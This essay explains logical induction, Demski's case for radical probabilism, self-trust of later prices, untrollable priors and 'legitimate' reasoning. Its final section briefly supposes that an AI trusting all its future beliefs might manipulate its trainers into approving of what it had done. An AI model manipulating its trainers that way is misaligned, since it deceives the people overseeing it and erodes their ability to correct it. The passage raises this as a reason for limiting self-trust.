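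The condition "if it converges" is unnecessary when there is feedback. Suppose the weights are zero except on certain days, spaced so that an efficient algorithm can determine whether one sentence is true before the next one is priced. Then the bias converges to zero. If it did not, a trader could stake a fixed fraction of its wealth on each of these sentences and sell on the next chosen day, when the price would be close to the sentence's truth value. The trader's gains would compound, and it could never lose more than its starting dollar.

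Bayesians have a similar theorem. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must give probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run. This is only the forecaster's expectation, and it can be wrong. In Demski's coin example, whenever heads are three ahead, the Bayesian's odds are 8:1 for the heads-biased hypothesis, and the forecast for the next toss is about 63% heads. Heads are three ahead infinitely often, but the next toss lands heads on only half of those occasions. Dawid's theorem allows this because the Bayesian gave a fair coin probability zero. The feedback theorem for logical inductors doesn't rely on a prior and applies to every sequence that meets its conditions.

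### Trusting one's later prices

Skyrms's argument required today's probability to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. Logical inductors come to satisfy a version of this condition in which the later price may result from further reasoning alone. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value, on day n, of an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 as the average price of the n sentences "the quantity is above 0", "the quantity is above 1/n" and so on, up to "the quantity is above (n − 1)/n". They prove that, for any efficiently generated list of sentences and any efficiently computable choice of later days, the difference between the nth sentence's price on day n and the day-n expected value of its price on the later day approaches zero as n grows.

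Suppose a sentence costs 40 cents today and its expected price next month is 50 cents. A trader could buy the sentence and sell, for 50 cents, a claim that pays whatever the sentence costs next month. When the claim came due, the trader would sell the sentence, pay the claim with the proceeds, and keep 10 cents. So although a logical inductor can make large revisions, in the long run it can't expect them to go in a particular direction.

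Full deference is a stronger requirement, and it fails for sentences about the reasoner's own prices. It requires that if the reasoner supposes its later price for a sentence will be exactly 50 cents, it now gives the sentence 50% on that supposition. The language of arithmetic can express sentences about the reasoner's prices because an algorithm computes those prices.

Some sentences refer to their own price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, they could exploit any price a market gave this sentence. Traders whose orders must change continuously with the price can exploit a daily series of these sentences only if the prices keep straying from 50 cents by some fixed amount. A logical inductor's prices for them therefore approach 50 cents, and eventually get so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side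 they are on.

Full deference gives the wrong answer for the sentence "this sentence's price next month will be below 50 cents". If that price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so a reasoner who supposes that price should give the sentence a probability of zero, not the 50% that full deference requires.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker result with a gradual condition. Choose a threshold x and define a weight that is 0 if the later price is x or less, rises in a straight line as the price increases, and reaches 1 slightly above x. Apart from an error that vanishes as n grows,

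expected value of (truth of the sentence × weight) ≥ x · (expected weight)

where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. Roughly, on the supposition that its later price for a sentence will be above 95 cents, the reasoner now gives the sentence at least 95%, even if today's price is low. Otherwise a trader could buy a bet on the sentence, scaled by the weight, for less than 95 cents per unit and sell the same number of shares later at more than 95 cents. The size of the later sale varies continuously with the price, so the criterion covers this trader. It would not cover one that sold only if the price were exactly 50 cents.

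The self-referential sentence is consistent with this result. If the threshold is 49 cents and the weight rises steeply enough, the reasoner expects the weight to be about 1 and gives the sentence a probability of about 50%, which is more than 49%. If the threshold is 50 cents, it expects a weight near zero, so both sides of the inequality are near zero.

### Slow convergence and uncertain generalisations

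All these guarantees concern the long run, and no algorithm can compute in general when the prices of theorems will become reliable. The guarantees also concern sequences, and don't determine what the price of any single sentence should be on a given day.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between zero and $1. If the price instead fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

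The consistency of Peano arithmetic is an example. For each n, the axioms can prove that no derivation of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols. By provability induction, a logical inductor comes to believe these statements in a timely manner, even if the nth statement covers derivations of up to f(n) symbols, where f is any computable function. But if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the general statement that no derivation of a contradiction exists. Its price therefore stays below $1 in the limit, even though the price of every instance approaches $1.

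The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner should become certain of a true generalisation as it sees all its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method can meet this standard if it also avoids certainty about unsettled sentences and its beliefs approach even a very weak form of coherence. Logical inductors are computable and have the other two properties, so they can't meet Gaifman's standard.

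Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove a related result that helps explain the difficulty. They consider coherent probabilities that give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and make the probability of a generalisation the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true. If a formula of arithmetic could define such probabilities, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. A formula of arithmetic can always define the limits a computable market approaches, so no computable market can approach such probabilities.

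Mercier and colleagues then weaken the requirements by replacing truth with provability. Formulas of arithmetic can define some of the resulting probabilities, but no algorithm can compute them. Logical inductors are consistent with this result, since an algorithm can compute their daily prices, which are not fully coherent, but not their limiting prices, which are. They are coherent only in the limit because they reason about arithmetic by algorithm, not because they use markets.

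A predictor that need not be computable can have stronger guarantees, at least when predicting a sequence of bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a Bayesian predictor that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the likely outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same device. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, which avoids paradox much as continuous orders do in the market.

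Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern, but Kusum's can learn it because one of its hypotheses applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. If a K-bit program with access to those forecasts can specify that hypothesis, the predictor will give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most K + C times, where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule.

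The same method yields unbiasedness and calibration results that hold on every sequence. Kusum weakens the contrast Demski drew with the coin, since a Bayesian can learn part of a pattern without a hypothesis that describes the whole source. But no algorithm can compute this predictor's forecasts, and Demski suspected the same of priors with general guarantees.

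## Demski's case that logical induction is radical probabilism made concrete

In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski argues that logical induction is a detailed version of Jeffrey's philosophy. Jeffrey gave up any universal rule for changing beliefs, but he left no method that could be programmed. Garrabrant and colleagues did have an algorithm, though they designed it for logical uncertainty, a problem that seems to have played no part in Jeffrey's thinking. Demski adds that he can't imagine being very interested in Jeffrey's philosophy without logical uncertainty.

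### Five assumptions

Demski uses Jeffrey's term "dogmatic probabilism" for the view that every rational change of belief happens by conditioning. He divides the view into five assumptions, which the table compares with Jeffrey's position and logical induction.

| Assumption | Radical probabilism | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs change over time | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Beliefs at any one time are coherent | Keeps it | Achieves it only in the limit |
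| Only observations give reasons to change beliefs | Drops it | Drops it |
| Observations become certain | Drops it | Keeps it for proved sentences |
| Conditional probabilities stay the same after an observation (rigidity) | Drops it | Drops it |

Jeffrey's two conditions for updating by conditioning are certainty and rigidity. A third assumption, that only observations matter, rules out any other kind of belief change. Radical probabilists replace all three with the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent.

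The parallel is weakest on certainty. Once the deductive process lists a sentence, that sentence is true in every plausible world, much as an observation becomes certain for a Bayesian. The deductive process has no counterpart to the listener who is 90% sure of hearing Gielgud. Demski grants that logical induction does not involve uncertain evidence "in exactly Jeffrey's sense", but he says it does include reasoning that moves a particular belief to a level short of certainty, after which other beliefs may have to change too.

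### Changing one's mind by thinking

Demski uses the term "fluid update" for a change of belief that does not keep conditional probabilities fixed. He contrasts it with a planned response, as when someone decides in advance that if a UFO landed in their yard, they would believe they were hallucinating. But they might not know how they would react to a convincing proof that P = NP (roughly, that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check) until they had studied the proof.

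The Dutch book argument for rigidity covers only planned updates. Demski imagines a dogmatic probabilist objecting that every change of belief must come from some mechanism. The objector argues that if a programmer writes the mechanism down as a formula, its results are predictable, so the updates must be rigid. Logical uncertainty provides an answer, since a reasoner can know its own program exactly and still be unable to predict next month's beliefs without a month's worth of computing.

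The bookie must also be unable to predict how the agent's beliefs will change. In the online discussion of the essay, a reader asked what would stop a bookie with much more computing power from predicting these changes. Demski replied that logical induction counts only traders with polynomial-time strategies. The traditional condition is that the bookie knows the agent's present beliefs but not its future ones, which makes little sense if the future beliefs can be computed from the present ones. Logical induction therefore gives a precise meaning to the bookie's ignorance, on which Jeffrey's position depends.

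In Demski's example of a belief that changes through thought alone, a heuristic makes it very likely that a number N is prime. Invented figures show how this differs from Jeffrey's rule. A reasoner starts with a 10% probability that N is prime. It gives "N + 2 is prime" a probability of 20% if N is prime and 10% if not, or 11% overall. The heuristic then raises the probability that N is prime to 99%. Under Jeffrey's rule, the probability that N + 2 is prime must become 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 19.9%.

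But suppose that while applying the heuristic, the reasoner divides N by 3 and gets a remainder of 1. Then N + 2 is divisible by 3, and the probability that it is prime should fall to about zero. In a market, traders who check remainders would sell "N + 2 is prime" while others were buying "N is prime". No formula determines how far one price must move when the other does. The criterion requires only that, over a long sequence of such sentences, the prices come to reflect the relationships between them.

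### How much of Bayes remains

A defender of Jeffrey's rule could reply that the reasoner learned two things and should have used a finer partition. The probabilities start at 2% that both numbers are prime, 8% that only N is, 9% that only N + 2 is and 81% that neither is. They end at about 0%, 99%, 0% and 1%. Jeffrey's rule can represent this change, as it can almost any change on a fine enough partition, but only if someone supplies the four final probabilities, which the rule then returns unchanged. Demski concedes that there may be no point in describing updates this way. Even a finer partition doesn't let the rule describe every change in a logical inductor's prices, because they may rise from zero and the rule can't raise a probability of zero.

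Conditional probabilities are still useful as forecasts. Demski proposes that if an agent is sure to learn whether E is true, its beliefs should satisfy

P_now(A|E) = expected value, given E, of P_later(A)

In the example, let E be "N is prime" and A be "N + 2 is prime". A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Suppose the reasoner thinks these equally likely and gives N + 2 no chance of being prime in the first case and a 40% chance in the second. The reasoner then expects 20% on average, which was its original conditional probability, although after checking the remainder it will be at zero or 40%. Demski does not prove this principle and warns that it probably needs extra conditions. He returns to it in *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), where he adds that people can be surprised by their own updates because they had not imagined a situation vividly enough, and that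 this need not be irrational.

Others are still looking for formal rules for particular kinds of non-rigid change. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, develops one for when someone learns that E is true and also changes their view of what makes it true. The example about whether N is prime is similar, because the reasoner becomes more confident that N is prime and also learns which kind of prime it would be.

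Logical induction is compatible with conditioning too. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that replacing a logical inductor's prices each day with its prices conditional on some sentence S gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus S. The conditional price of A is the price of "A and S" divided by the price of S, capped at $1. The cap is necessary because early prices may be incoherent. If "A and S" cost 12 cents on day 17 and S cost 1 cent, the uncapped conditional price would be $12. The theorem also covers conditioning on a growing list of sentences, so one could start with a market that assumes no axioms of arithmetic and add them day by day.

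This theorem connects two sets of axioms but does not describe how one day's prices lead to the next day's. The conditional prices on day 101 come from the original market's prices on day 101, which need not follow from its prices on day 100 by any simple rule. But changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market satisfies the criterion, so a reasoner that learns S on day 100 can use the conditional prices from then on and still be a logical inductor for the enlarged axioms. The criterion therefore permits conditioning on new axioms but does not require it.

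Whether radical probabilism counts as non-Bayesian depends on what "Bayesian" means. Demski thinks the core of Bayesianism is that probabilities are subjective, a view radical probabilists take further than most. By that standard Jeffrey was a Bayesian, and radical probabilism departs from standard Bayesianism only in how beliefs change.

### Can hidden evidence explain every change?

Another reader defended conditioning with the example of a neighbour who phones to say that a burglar alarm is ringing. Suppose the alarm rings in 90% of burglaries and on 10% of other nights, and the neighbour is four times as likely to phone if it is ringing. If the call is treated as virtual evidence, it favours a burglary by 3.7 (0.9 × 4 + 0.1) to 1.3 (0.1 × 4 + 0.9). A Bayesian can instead add the event "the neighbour phoned" to the model and condition on it. If the neighbour phones 80% of the time when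 the alarm is ringing and 20% of the time when it is not, this gives the same ratio, 0.74 to 0.26. More generally, an agent that doubts its senses can condition on "I received this message".

Demski replied that the model would then have to represent everything that might distort the message, and that the usual guarantees that a Bayesian will learn depend on one of its hypotheses being true. The reader accepted the second point but thought the first was only a matter of degree, since every model has to represent some sources of error.

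Demski's main reply was that in logical induction there is generally no event already in the model to condition on. In the earlier market, a price rose from 47.5 to 52 cents because one trader had made money elsewhere. We can describe this change as virtual evidence with a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, and even invent an event with that ratio, but only after finding the new price, which we need to calculate the ratio. The algorithm produces the change by finding prices at which the traders' orders balance, not by applying Bayes' theorem. More than one set of prices may balance the orders, so even a complete list of them might not determine the new beliefs.

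Demski also considers the possibility that every update comes from an unseen observation. He imagines a roommate who is a perfect Bayesian but whose observations are mostly hidden from you. You can't explain every change in the roommate's beliefs, but you can still judge whether those beliefs are reasonable. Any update that raises no probability from zero could have come from a hidden observation. Demski's Jeffrey sees no reason why every update should have one. Demski adds that Bayesians with hidden evidence need not converge or become calibrated, so radical probabilism places stricter requirements on a reasoner than this explanation does.

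None of these replies shows how to build a reasoner without inputs that it treats as certain. Demski likes Jeffrey's idea of removing the boundary between observation and inference, but he has not seen Jeffrey explain how. Logical induction has this boundary too, because the deductive process supplies sentences that the model always accepts as true.

In February 2025 Demski suggested a way to soften this boundary. He treats the deductive process as a trader with unlimited money that buys every proved sentence until its price reaches $1. Other traders could provide weaker evidence. For example, a camera in dim light might control a trader with a limited budget that buys "the cloth is red" only when it costs less than 80 cents. Its purchases would be evidence, because they push up the price, and predictions, because later prices could show they were mistaken. This is much closer to Jeffrey's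 uncertain evidence.

The deductive process can safely have unlimited money because it never reverses a decision. It only transfers money from traders who bet against a theorem to those who bet on it. A trader that always keeps the price of some sentence above 5 cents might be safe by itself, but it would conflict with a deductive process that also had unlimited money and had refuted the sentence. Demski has not worked out exactly which traders could safely have unlimited money. He thinks AI training needs a similar approach for questions where feedback on the answer is no more reliable than the arguments for it.

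### Convergence and the untrollable prior

Demski's claim that radical probabilism demands convergence and calibration has a weak point. The bookie in an ordinary Dutch book is certain to gain, but the traders who enforce these properties in logical induction can lose money.

Demski accepts that someone who insists on guaranteed gains can't use these arguments. He cites Zabell's separate proof of convergence, but he is unsure whether other versions of radical probabilism guarantee calibration. So his contrast with the hidden Bayesian is better supported for logical induction than for Jeffrey's philosophy in general.

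Some Bayesians that are uncertain about logic can also guarantee convergence, although Demski first found a negative result. His *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) shows that if a computable Bayesian conditions on each theorem it sees, someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push its probabilities for many sentences up and down forever while showing it only true statements.

This "troll" lowers the probability of A by proving that A implies some sentence B that the reasoner thinks less than 50% likely given A. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, and B has a probability of 40% given A. A proof of "A implies B" rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had a probability of 30%. That leaves 20% for A and 50% for not-A, so the probability of A falls to 2/7, or about 29%. The troll can repeat this with other sentences because no algorithm can separate all provable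 statements from all refutable ones, so a computable reasoner will always underestimate some provable ones. To raise the probability of A, the troll does the same to not-A.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a solution by Sam Eisenstat. In his prior, nature draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence positive weight. Nature rejects any draw that contradicts earlier ones by Boolean logic alone. When a sentence is proved, the reasoner conditions on nature having drawn it at that point in the sequence.

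A could still be the next sentence drawn no matter how many implications the troll reveals, so A's probability can't fall below A's weight until A is refuted. It also can't rise above 1 minus the weight of not-A until A is proved. An algorithm can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy. They converge even for sentences that are never proved or refuted, and their limits depend on which sentences are eventually proved but not on the order of the proofs. If every provable sentence is eventually proved, the limits are also coherent.

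The protection is weak for most sentences. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. For nearly all the others, the limits still allow swings between 1% and 99% before the probabilities settle. Even after a long run of sentences of one kind, the prior still assumes that nature draws from the same distribution, so it can't learn which kinds tend to turn up.

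In *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski calls logical induction "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty", though he hopes similar priors will achieve more. Eisenstat's result means convergence alone can't justify giving up conditioning. The stronger argument for logical induction is that it both converges and learns patterns in a timely manner.

### Which changes to trust

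Radical probabilism allows a rational update to be almost anything, but on Demski's account a radical probabilist need not accept every future belief regardless of how it came about. His example is a psychedelic pill that rewrites a person's beliefs. The person might trust whatever they would conclude after another hour of thought, without yet knowing what that would be, and still refuse the pill. Demski explains that radical probabilists trust a process of reasoning, which the pill would interrupt. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, he admitted that it did not, and that it was what he saw as their sensible interpretation.

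Logical induction makes part of this idea precise. A logical inductor comes to trust its later prices as its algorithm defines them, but it need not trust the prices its computer displays tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could have corrupted the calculation.

But the criterion does not rule out the pill. Suppose a reasoner follows one logical inductor for three days and then switches permanently to another for the same deductive process. Demski says the switch may be irrational even if both sequences of beliefs are rational, because the reasoner may have no reason beforehand to trust the second inductor. The combined sequence still satisfies the criterion, because it differs from the second inductor's on only three days. The objection to switching therefore has to come from the reasoner's beliefs about the second inductor before the switch.

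Two logical inductors may never trust each other on some questions. Demski expects them to agree eventually where they get enough feedback, though he relies on an unpublished theorem. On sentences that the axioms don't settle, one may have no reason to defer to the other, even if the other has been thinking for far longer. A critic of his 2025 proposal saw a similar problem with using logical induction to model philosophical reasoning. Proofs can correct people's intuitions in mathematics, but in philosophy people who start with different intuitions might never agree, even on questions that seem to have objective answers.

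Demski is more cautious in *Legitimate Deliberation*, where he argues that even the weakened form of self-trust in logical induction is unrealistic for people, who forget things and are sometimes drunk or exhausted. For example, you shouldn't defer to your opinion a year from now about what you had for lunch yesterday. An AI that trusted all its future beliefs might manipulate its trainers into approving of what it had done.

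Demski therefore recommends trusting future beliefs only to the extent that the reasoning behind them is "legitimate", his word for whatever makes reasoning deserve trust. He lists dozens of possible signs of legitimacy, including logical validity, few assumptions and surviving attempts at disproof. Resistance to Dutch books, the main basis of his 2020 account, is now one of these signs. He suspects that no simple theory covers them all, and that people and AI systems would have to keep improving their understanding of legitimacy together. One reader replied that people's ideas of legitimacy also conflict, so slightly different starting points could lead to different conclusions.
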